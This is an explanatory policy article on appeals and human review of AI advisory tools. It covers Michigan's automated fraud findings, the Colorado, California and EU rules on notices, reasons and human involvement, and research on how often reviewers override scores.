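# Appeal windows and human review in AI advisory tools

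## What it means to review a machine recommendation

Banks, employers, landlords, hospitals and public agencies use software that scores, ranks or classifies people and recommends what to do about them. For example, a tool might estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan or pick out the job applicants worth interviewing. A person or a system then makes the decision that takes effect, such as refusing the loan. Reviewing a recommendation means checking it against the facts of the case, with the power to depart from it, before or after the decision.

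In practice, the difference between a recommendation and a decision depends on what people do with the output. Suppose a loan officer sees a score for each applicant and goes along with it 99 times in 100. The score may have settled almost all of those cases. But an officer who studies every file and has a very good tool will also agree with it nearly every time, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the score is deciding the cases. A better test is whether the applicant would have got the opposite answer if the same file had come with the opposite score. If so, the recommendation is working as the decision, even if the officer formally makes it.

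Judges and regulators have begun to apply rules on automated decisions even where a person makes the final decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender draws on strongly, even though the lender decides whether to lend. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a lower bar. It applies where a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or recommending. In draft rules of August 2026, the state's Department of Law proposed to presume such influence whenever a decision-maker had looked at a person's score or ranking and the outcome agreed with it. A company could rebut the presumption, but according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws*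 (2026), it might have to keep evidence that its staff had judged independently. The department was still working on this point in its draft of 6 October.

A decision is also harder to dispute when a person makes the final call. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that people can misuse a sound prediction or make up for a bad one. Anyone who wants to object has to find out what the tool produced and what the person did with it. Huang and Grote set this problem aside and analyse only fully automated decisions, which limits how far their conclusions apply to advisory tools.

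### Who can object, and when

Suppose a landlord uses a tool to screen lease renewals. The tool advises against renewing one tenant's lease because her file lists violations. An earlier inquiry cleared her of all of them, but the tool's data do not include that result.

The tenant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. The landlord is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool to make decisions, and the firm that built the tool is the developer. The employee in the landlord's office who receives the advice is the professional user, who in other settings might be a clinician, a caseworker or a recruiter. If the tenant objects, a reviewer has to examine the matter again. In a small office, the reviewer may be the employee who received the advice, which is a weakness.

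The employee can override the recommendation by rejecting it and renewing the lease anyway. This is the easiest correction because nothing has happened to the tenant yet, but the employee has to know about the clearance or have some reason to look for it. Once the landlord has refused to renew, the tenant can appeal, that is, ask for a fresh examination of the decision, normally within a fixed period called the appeal window. An appeal that takes four months does her little good if she has to move out after two, so the decision or the tool can also be paused. A stay postpones the effect of one decision during the review. A suspension takes the whole tool out of use, which would be sensible if the landlord found that the data lacked clearances for every tenant.

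### Contesting a result, or changing it next time

A person with an unfavourable result can change her circumstances to get a better one next time, which researchers call recourse, or she can contest the result as wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by their assumptions. Recourse takes the decision to be valid, while contesting presumes that it may be incorrect and looks for evidence against it. For example, someone refused a loan could pay off other debts and apply again, or she could contest the refusal by claiming that she would have repaid.

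Huang and Grote add that recourse and contesting require different information. Recourse concerns a future decision, so the person needs facts about what she can change. For example, a rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. Contesting concerns a past decision and often depends on things she cannot change, such as her race or age, which the deployer should not have used. Recourse also presumes that the parties cooperate, whereas a deployer whose decision is contested may lose trust or face liability if an error is exposed, so it has some incentive to hide it.

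The tenant's case shows how poorly recourse can substitute for review. A landlord offering recourse would tell her to go a year without violations. She has no violations, so following that advice would mean accepting a false record as true. A deployer that answers every complaint with tips for next time is not offering review.

A decision process is contestable if people can challenge a result and have it corrected, but scholars disagree about how much the term "contestability" covers. Huang and Grote define it narrowly as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the deployer revoke a decision. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review but not necessarily to win it. They treat whether the model should be used at all as a separate question of justification, where developers and deployers carry the burden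 of proof, whereas a person contesting a decision has to find the error.

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, take a much broader view. Their definition covers influence over "either the immediate outcomes or future decision-making processes", so a run of complaints that leads a company to retrain its model counts as well. (Confusingly, they use "recourse" for disputing an outcome. The vocabulary has not settled.)

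Huang and Grote argue against the broad account in the "contestable AI by design" framework of Alfrink and colleagues (2023), which holds that a system should be open to human intervention throughout its life, from first design to daily use. Alfrink and colleagues reviewed research papers from 2016 to 2021 and drew from them five features of a system and six practices for the people who build and run it. The features are built-in safeguards (for example, a second system whose disagreement sends a case to a human), controls for correcting an output, explanations that include a justification, a channel for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. The practices are anticipating harms, letting affected groups argue over design choices, checking quality before launch, checking it again after launch, training users, and third-party oversight. The evidence for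 the framework is weak because many of the reviewed papers propose untested measures, and Alfrink and colleagues had not yet tried out the framework as a whole.

Huang and Grote want to keep the two separate because the information that justifies a model for a whole population can differ greatly from the information one person needs about her own case. The narrow definition does seem sharper for judging whether this tenant can challenge this decision, since one can check what the landlord told her. But it relies on the person who knows least to make the challenge, and it misses errors that nobody complains about, of which Michigan had tens of thousands.

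### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what people stated in their benefit claims with what their employers reported. Michigan Public (2015), the state's public radio network, reported that when the two did not match, the system issued a finding of fraud without any human involvement. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, after which the finding became final and the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds without going to court. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average.

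*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that staff re-examined 40,195 cases that MiDAS had resolved alone and nobody had appealed, and reversed 85 per cent of the fraud findings. Accounts of the case usually present these figures as the total number of claims MiDAS flagged and its overall error rate. In most of the reversals, according to the agency, people had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not meant to defraud anyone. On this account, the typical error was the finding of intent, on which the fourfold penalty depended.

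In other cases the fault lay in the wage data. Employers report wages by the quarter, and someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits for the next six can look, on an average, as if she had been earning throughout. In an interim count of cases with some staff involvement, the State of Michigan (2017) attributed 72 per cent of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages. That is hard to square with the later statement that most people had been overpaid, and it leaves uncertain how many of them owed nothing. (A figure of 93 per cent also circulates. It comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered.)

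Fraud findings were often reversed even when a person had been involved. The computer had passed another 22,589 cases to an investigator, and staff later reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings in those cases, compared with 85 per cent of findings made without an investigator. The difference does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not pick at random which cases they saw.

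People had the right to appeal throughout, and they used it in 4,955 cases, or roughly one in fourteen. In another 62,784 cases they had a penalty and did not appeal. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes two men who objected and still ran into problems. Grant Bauserman learned in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he protested in time through the agency's website. The agency still took his tax refund the following June, because his pending protest did not suspend the decision. It did not declare its findings "null and void" and return the money until September 2015. Teddy Broe missed the appeal window because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he had stopped using once his benefits ended. When he wrote to explain this, the agency first rejected his appeal as late.

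Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and gave the job to trained staff. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the court allowed the plaintiffs to sue for damages in July 2022, and that a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people followed. The agency's review had covered cases against 49,910 people. The settlement covered far fewer partly because of another deadline, since the court had ruled in 2019 that claimants had to file within six months of losing the money.

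### Which rules apply, and from when

The oldest relevant rule, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the regulation permits such a decision, the person affected can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the outcome. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 under an amended timetable, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety law.

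California and Colorado have rules that apply sooner. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules on automated decisions in employment, housing, education, finance and healthcare cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and companies already using such tools must comply by 1 January 2027. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, signed in May 2026 to replace a 2024 law, takes effect the same day and sets a lower threshold, covering tools that materially influence a decision. If the landlord's employee really weighs the tool's advice, the lease case probably falls outside California's rules but within Colorado's, which expressly cover residential leases.

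A system like MiDAS, however, would probably not be covered in Colorado. The statute covers public benefits but exempts fraud-prevention technology. The Department of Law also wrote in October that the act does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

The department adopted its implementing rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department had joined the case. On 27 April, the US District Court for the District of Colorado issued an order that the parties had agreed to. Under that *Minute Order* (2026), the state's attorney general may not even open an investigation into violations of the old law or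 its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from final adoption of the rules to make that request, so its deadline is 17 December if the 28 days began on 19 November. The order doesn't cover what happens if xAI files nothing. The statute remains valid, so a tenant in Colorado can ask for a human review from 1 January. But the statute gives affected people no right to sue under it, so nobody can yet penalise a landlord who ignores the request.

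## Who may see a recommendation and the reasons for it

A tenant who asks for a human review has to give the reviewer something to look for. In the lease case, she can point out the missing clearance only if she knows that a tool advised the landlord and that its data listed violations against her. The employee who read the advice needed the same facts earlier, in time to override it. Legislators have given each of the people involved different access:

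| | Colorado | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Professional user | The output. The developer's account of intended uses and known limits goes to the deployer | For high-risk systems, what it takes to interpret the output and understand the system's limits |
| Affected person | The fact that the deployer used a tool, and the tool's role. On request, its name, version, developer and data sources, and her own data | Her own data and the logic of an automated decision. For high-risk systems, the tool's role and the main elements of the decision |
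| Reviewer | Primary evidence, intended use, limits, categories of inputs, principal factors | No itemised list |
| Regulator | Records that developers and deployers must keep | Documentation, training data and, as a last resort, source code |

Under the Colorado General Assembly's act, the reviewer gets the most information. A review counts as meaningful only if the reviewer considers the available primary evidence and can understand what the output was for, where it is unreliable, what kinds of data went in and which factors mainly produced it. The developer must already give the deployer much of this information, along with instructions for monitoring the tool and a statement of uses it knows to be harmful. But the act does not require the deployer to pass any of it on to the professional user. A landlord using such a tool must therefore inform whoever re-examines a refusal, but need not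 inform the employee who could have prevented it. The EU's AI Act does better, at least for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to build them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output and understand the system's limits.

Only the attorney general enforces Colorado's act, which gives outside auditors no role. In the EU, the authorities that enforce the AI Act can demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data. They can also demand its source code if testing has not settled whether the system complies.

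### Colorado's disclosures, step by step

Before using the tool, the landlord must clearly notify tenants that it uses such a tool in decisions about them and tell them how to find out more. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link near where the transaction happens, but a tenant waiting to hear about a renewal could easily miss it. California requires more at this stage. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business there must describe the categories of personal information that affect the output, how it uses the output, what the human does, and what happens to people who opt out.

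After an adverse outcome, the Colorado landlord has 30 days to send the tenant a plain-language description of the decision, the tool's role in it, and her rights. How much she learns depends on what counts as describing the tool's role. The Colorado Department of Law's August proposal, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, gives the example of an employer telling a rejected applicant that an automated system produced a score and that the score counted as much as the interviewers' scores. Under the October draft, Mondaq (2026) reports, the description would still have to cover any human reviewers and state whether the tool's data were incomplete or the refusal was automatic. This would help with the difficulty Huang and Grote raised of distinguishing the tool's part in a decision from the person's.

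The tenant can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. In August the department wanted deployers to name every source, tracing the information through any data brokers to its origin, and to put all this on a web page that people could open without proving who they were. The October draft allowed 15 days for an answer. The act itself has a weakness, because the deployer has to give only the details that the developer has supplied.

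Her own data are the most important thing she may see, and she gets them last. The act entitles her to instructions for requesting the data and correcting errors in them. The August proposal would require the deployer to give her every input about her, along with the final score, rank, classification, recommendation or other inference. The department illustrated the right to review with a tenant in almost exactly her position, who discovers the missing clearances only when the data arrive. Both drafts gave the deployer 45 days to respond to a data request. If the landlord used all 45 days and all of the 30 days before them, she could wait 75 days to learn what the mistake was, even if she requested the data on the day the notice came.

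She also can't correct everything she may see. She can have the record of violations corrected, but the act exempts opinions, predictions and scores from correction. To get rid of a bad score, she has to have the decision reconsidered using the corrected data.

These steps do not apply to much of medicine and insurance. Hospitals and other bodies subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, only have to give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", unless a tool decides who qualifies for financial assistance. The steps still apply to their job applicants. Insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms and consumer data are treated as already complying.

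### The duty to give principal reasons

The act does not expressly require the landlord to explain why it refused. In August the department tried to add that requirement. A deployer would have had to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome specifically, citing a credit score and length of employment, for example, rather than "internal standards or policies." If a reason was based on an inference, the deployer would have had to identify the inference and the data behind it. If it was based on a score, the deployer would have had to give the person the score. In one example, a renter pays a larger deposit because a tool rated her likelihood of damaging property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

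A deployer that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would have been in breach, which would have put pressure on developers too. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, written for employers, concluded that a tool would be unusable for employment decisions in the state if its vendor could not produce the reasons behind an individual output.

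In October the department removed the stand-alone duty, although Mondaq notes that the phrase "principal reasons" stayed in several of the examples. The department may have removed the duty because the act's list of topics for the attorney general's rules includes the categories of data and how to describe the tool's role, but not reasons. Business groups were also pressing the department to stay within the act. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that even the October draft went beyond the act in several places.

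The published summaries don't settle whether the rules adopted on 19 November restored the duty. The National Law Review lists the 30-day disclosure, access to the data used and the right to correct them. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) covers the notices and the test for when a tool influences a decision. Neither mentions principal reasons. A law firm advising employers would be unlikely to omit such a consequential duty, so the rules probably did not restore it, but a deployer should check the adopted text before relying on that.

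Borrowers would lose least without a requirement to give reasons, because a federal rule, Regulation B, already requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit. The department's August wording closely followed that rule. Tenants and job applicants have no general equivalent. A landlord who refuses someone because of a consumer report must identify the agency that supplied it and disclose any credit score relied on, but need not explain how the report or score led to the refusal.

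### Explanations under EU law

In the EU, Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this phrase meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because the agency's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce that rating. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either one. The Court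 suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

That suggestion resembles the advice a deployer gives for recourse, but it can also help someone contest a decision. Suppose the agency tells her that she would have passed without a certain unpaid debt. If the debt is real, she learns what to pay off, and if she never had it, she has found the error. The Court also made this connection, reasoning that people need an explanation to use their rights under Article 22.

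This route is limited to solely automated decisions, in the wide sense the SCHUFA ruling gave the term. If the landlord's employee really weighs the advice, the tenant can get a copy of her data but has no right to know the logic behind it. California has a similar gap. Zweifel-Keegan reports that people can obtain the output, the parameters that generated it and an explanation of how the business used it, but only where the tool substantially replaces human judgement.

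Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions in which a person has the final say. Someone affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the deployer based it on the output of a listed high-risk system and it has legal or similarly serious effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. "Main elements" is vaguer than "principal reasons", and the EU's courts have yet to interpret it. Still, the explanation must cover the decision as well as the tool, which Colorado's act does not expressly require. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits but not a private landlord's screening of tenants, so the lease case would fall outside Article 86 unless the tool was really scoring the applicant's credit. The right also depends on a system counting as high-risk,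 and the high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before then.

### Trade secrets

A competitor who learned exactly how one of these tools works could copy it, so every regime lets companies withhold some information. The regimes differ on who checks whether a claimed secret is genuine.

In Colorado, companies decide for themselves whether information is a trade secret. A deployer may withhold a trade secret from the affected person if it notifies her, and a developer may withhold information from the deployer on the same condition. Information can therefore be withheld at two stages, and a landlord who truthfully notifies a tenant may not know the withheld information himself. To limit this problem, the August proposal required developers to cite their legal authority for withholding information and find another way to convey what was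 required without revealing the secret. It required deployers only to notify the affected person. A tenant who suspects that a trade secret claim is spurious can complain to the attorney general, but the act gives her no procedure for having the claim examined.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling moved that judgement to the data protection authority or the court. A company that objects to disclosure because of trade secrets must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would endanger a business secret. This arrangement is better for someone with a strong case and time to wait, but less useful to a tenant who has to leave in two months, because an authority has to take up the dispute before she sees anything.

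Most individual complaints involve little conflict between protecting the developer's secrets and explaining a recommendation. Those secrets are its source code, its model weights and perhaps the precise weight of each factor. A tenant, for example, needs to know that her file lists violations and that they counted against her, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from that. Cases are harder when the person's data are correct but she thinks the model treats them wrongly, because the explanation she needs begins to describe the model itself.

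### Arguments over fuller reasons

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, submitted a comment to the Colorado department in October arguing for specific reasons. *Making review rights usable* (2026), Contestability's summary of the comment, describes Thornhill's example of a job applicant whose notice mentions only "employment information", which gives her nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, how the employer applied the requirement, or its conclusion. Thornhill also separates the factors that generated the tool's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it. An explanation of the score alone leaves out anything the recruiter added, which may have decided the case when the tool is advisory.

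The privacy organisation EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, called the October draft a positive step but made the more general objection that deployers could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility.

Experiments support part of this case. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 267 people judged a loan-approval process. The researchers varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome, and whether the stakes were high or low. Explanations raised people's sense that they had been properly informed, and the chance to contest raised their sense that the procedure was fair. Both feelings contributed to overall perceived fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. In written answers,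 participants wanted to understand the decision but also complained of too much information, which counts against sending people everything.

Those results concern how fair a process seems in a loan scenario. They do not show that people given explanations find more errors. The two could even pull apart, since a fluent explanation of a wrong decision might persuade someone not to appeal. So the better argument for specific reasons is Thornhill's, that without them an affected person often cannot tell which fact to dispute. (Whether the fact, once disputed, is enough to overturn the decision is a separate matter.)

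Companies object mainly to the cost. The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, responded to the August proposal in AFSA (2026), saying its members would have to draft a Colorado disclosure, build it into the systems that issue and service loans, and coordinate with third parties, possibly in under two months. The complaint about the timetable is fair, and a longer lead time would largely resolve it. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and noted that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Without one, nobody can say whether providing reasons would be expensive in itself or only because of the short deadline.

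SIFMA (2026), Wall Street's trade association, weighed the costs differently. Its September letter asked the department to let companies refuse human review of high-volume decisions, such as credit card denials, where reassessment would be commercially unreasonable, as long as the notice clearly stated the criteria behind the denial. For these firms, at least, giving reasons appears to be cheaper than reviewing decisions. The proposal would be bad for the tenant, who would learn that violations had counted against her but have nobody to show the clearance to.

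The other worry is that people who know what a tool looks for may game it by changing their answers. This is a good reason to keep some checks secret, and Colorado's act already protects fraud-prevention programmes that the law requires. It is a much weaker reason to withhold an explanation from someone after a refusal. A rejected applicant who learns that she needed twelve months of experience might lie about it next time, but she might have lied anyway, and an employer can check. If she instead works for another eight months to qualify, the employer is not harmed.

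## How a professional refuses a recommendation

The landlord's employee has four options when the tool advises against renewing the tenant's lease. He can accept the advice and refuse to renew, or reject the advice and renew. He can modify it, perhaps by renewing for six months instead of twelve. He can also defer, keeping the case open while he asks the tenant about the violations. Deferring is the option most likely to reveal the clearance, but a form that offers only "accept" and "reject" leaves it out.

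An employee can modify a recommendation by changing the outcome or the data behind it. If he renews the lease but leaves the violations on file, they will count against the tenant again next year. Correcting the file and rerunning the tool addresses both this year's decision and the record.

Whoever designs the form also sets a default, meaning what happens if the employee does nothing. If the refusal letter goes out on Friday unless he objects, a busy week has the same effect as agreement. If the lease renews unless he confirms the refusal, a busy week helps the tenant. Users may not depart from a default even-handedly, though. A bail reform in Kentucky set a recommended default for defendants from a risk score. Judges overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to a study by Albright that Lee, Alvero and colleagues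 (2026) describe in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*

### What disagreeing costs the user

Suppose the landlord's software asks for a written reason when the employee rejects the advice and for nothing when he follows it. Call p his own estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. Let L be how much he would mind following bad advice, M how much he would mind rejecting good advice, and c the bother of writing the reason. Rejecting is worth it to him when pL is greater than (1 − p)M + c, which rearranges to

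p > (M + c) / (L + M).

If he minds both mistakes equally (L = M = 1) and the form doesn't require a reason, he rejects the advice once he thinks it more likely wrong than right. If c is 0.2, he has to be more than 60 per cent sure it is wrong. But L and M measure how much the employee minds, and a tired employee may mind a stranger's eviction much less than the stranger does. If L and M drop to 0.25 with the same form, he has to be more than 90 per cent sure. If they drop to 0.2, he never rejects anything. The same text box therefore has little effect on a conscientious user but can stop an indifferent one from rejecting any advice.

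The formula also takes p as given. In practice, the employee's estimate of p depends on how carefully he checks the recommendation, and he has less reason to check if he knows that disagreeing means extra work.

Reasons for refusals can help the developer find where the tool goes wrong, and in Kentucky they might have helped to explain why judges departed so unevenly. A deployer can keep collecting them and remove most of the tilt by asking for a reason whether the professional accepts or refuses the recommendation, which adds c to both choices. The effort won't be completely equal if "I agree with the score" counts as a reason, so the form should ask for a fact from the file. Another option is to ask for a reason whenever the decision goes against the affected person, whatever the tool advised. That suits the lease case but not a child-abuse hotline, where the dangerous mistake may be to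 leave a family alone.

(The presumption of influence in Colorado's August draft would have given companies a motive to document agreement too.)

Requiring a second signature only for refusals makes disagreeing even harder, but it does not stop all sound refusals. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child welfare hotline where workers needed a supervisor's approval to override the tool. The workers were still less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong estimate of risk. That finding doesn't show how many other sound refusals the approval rule discouraged.

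For one kind of system, the EU's AI Act requires a second person's approval to accept a recommendation rather than to refuse it. When a tool identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have each confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt if EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, although their work is among the areas where a false match does most harm.

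Refusing a recommendation is also riskier for the user if managers hold refusals against them. A lender that tracks how each loan officer's overrides turn out will find the borrowers who defaulted after the officer approved them against the tool's advice. It will never find the good borrowers whom the officer turned away against the tool's advice, because nobody learns whether they would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes it in bail decisions, where courts can observe new offences only by the defendants they release. A tally of bad overrides therefore includes only the lenient mistakes, and an officer who understands this will learn to override the tool only to reject applicants. It would be fairer to have a colleague who has not seen the score re-examine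 a random sample of cases, including those where the officer agreed with the tool.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

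These are duties to make oversight possible, and Article 14 doesn't oblige the overseer to open a given file or disagree with anything. An "override" button on the screen of someone with 500 files a day might be enough to meet the developer's duties. The deployer's duties come from the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". An overseer without time to read the files could argue that she lacks support, but no court can have settled that yet because the duties start in December 2027.

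California instead uses human involvement to decide whether its rules on automated decisions apply. They apply to a business only if it uses a system's output without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives three conditions for involvement to count. The person must know how to use and interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

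An earlier draft covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a decision, which would have included much advisory software. After public comments, the agency narrowed the definition to make the rules simpler for businesses and closer to those of other jurisdictions, and it may revisit the definition. It also removed language about evaluating the need for human involvement from its risk-assessment rules.

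The landlord's employee could meet all three conditions and still get the tenant's case wrong. He knows what the warning means, he reads the whole file, and he can renew if he likes. The clearance is relevant, but it isn't in the file, and the conditions do not make clear whether he has to look for it. If he reads only the warning, he fails the second condition, but someone outside the office would have trouble proving it. In practice, by putting a qualified person in front of the screen, a business can avoid the duties to notify people, let them opt out and explain the output. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, presents this as a way to remove tools from the rules entirely, but concedes that it may not be practical when a tool ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

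British evidence supports that concession. UK law treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, takes meaningful involvement to mean that a person has real influence over the decision before it applies, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports on employers who use automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought the tools only supported their decisions, but the regulator found otherwise.

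An ICO case study describes a manager who sees each candidate's written answers and a score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions. The same manager can therefore make human decisions about some candidates and solely automated ones about others. An employer's average amount of review shows very little about how much review any rejected candidate received.

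### The corroboration duty in the No Robo Bosses Act

California's legislature went further for people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers discipline and dismissal, and its text appears in full in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for either. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. (It could presumably still dismiss the worker on other evidence.)

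With most advisory tools, a recommendation stands unless somebody objects. Here, the employer cannot rely primarily on an output until somebody has found support for it, so a reviewer who does nothing blocks that use.

The act's weak point is what it counts as support. The reviewer may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, but also the data that went into the output. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a picker because his scanner logged long gaps, and a faulty battery caused the gaps. If the reviewer checks the recommendation against the scanner log, it will look sound, but the shift supervisor may know about the battery. The lease case has the same problem, since checking the advice against a file that lacks the clearance would only confirm it. The word "corroborate" also encourages reviewers to look for agreement.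 The act would protect workers better if it required at least one source that the system had not used.

How often the duty applies will depend on the meaning of "primarily relies", which the act leaves undefined, as a commentary in the National Law Review points out. Employers will have a reason to describe their tools as one factor among many. The act partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied.

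The act's enforcement provisions are weak. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. Another National Law Review commentary, sympathetic to workers, criticizes the act because a dismissed employee can't recover lost wages under it. Workers may be able to sue for the penalties on the state's behalf, but $500 is small compared with a salary.

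### Whether people refuse the right recommendations

All of these rules are based on the assumption that people with the knowledge, time and authority to refuse recommendations will tend to refuse the bad ones. The evidence on this is mixed, and much of it comes from criminal courts.

The strongest study is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that helps judges decide on bail. Imai, Ben-Michael and their colleagues compared judges' decisions with and without the score, in a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Decisions made with and without it did not differ significantly in how often they were too lenient or too harsh, as measured by reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the first field trial of its kind and note that the lack of a significant difference held across gender and race.

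As with the loan officer who nearly always agrees with the score, the 70 per cent does not show how many cases the score decided. The trial measures the difference between the groups, and Lee and colleagues describe the score's overall effect on judges' decisions as small. The same team also compared the score's recommendations, which judges did not follow in three cases out of ten, with the decisions of judges working alone. The score misclassified more people than the judges did, and its errors suggested that it recommended cash bail too readily.

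Other studies of courts do not find judges becoming more obedient to algorithms either. Stevenson and Doleac found that after Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges used the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance, though they add that high-quality studies cover only a few tools, mostly in the United States.

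The largest experiment outside the courts took place in the admissions office of a selective American university in the 2022 cycle. Lee and colleagues built two models to predict whether an applicant would be admitted. The models used the same method and kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of past applications and the other on two. They were about equally accurate overall but gave 73 per cent of applicants different scores on a scale of one to ten. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see, so chance decided whether an applicant on whom the models disagreed got the higher or lower score. The officers saw only that score and did not know which model had produced it.

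The kinder score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the result is compatible with no effect. Lee and colleagues read this as evidence that the officers' judgement absorbs arbitrary differences between models, and they may be right. But the university admitted about 4 per cent of these applicants when they got the harsher score, so an effect of 0.42 points would mean about a tenth more admissions. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly 1.1 points, would mean about a quarter more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect on officers in general than against a modest one that would matter to a borderline applicant.

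Some laboratory work is much less reassuring. Lee and colleagues report that Sele and Chugunova found people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. This is close to the worst pattern for an overseer, whose main purpose is to catch large errors. Even correcting recommendations at random would reach the bad ones as often as the good. Advice may also change users' judgments very little. In one laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, algorithmic advice changed people's predictions about reoffending in 7 per cent of cases. In another, by Green and Chen, advice made people more accurate than a control group but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. The participants in such studies have usually been members of the public rather than judges.

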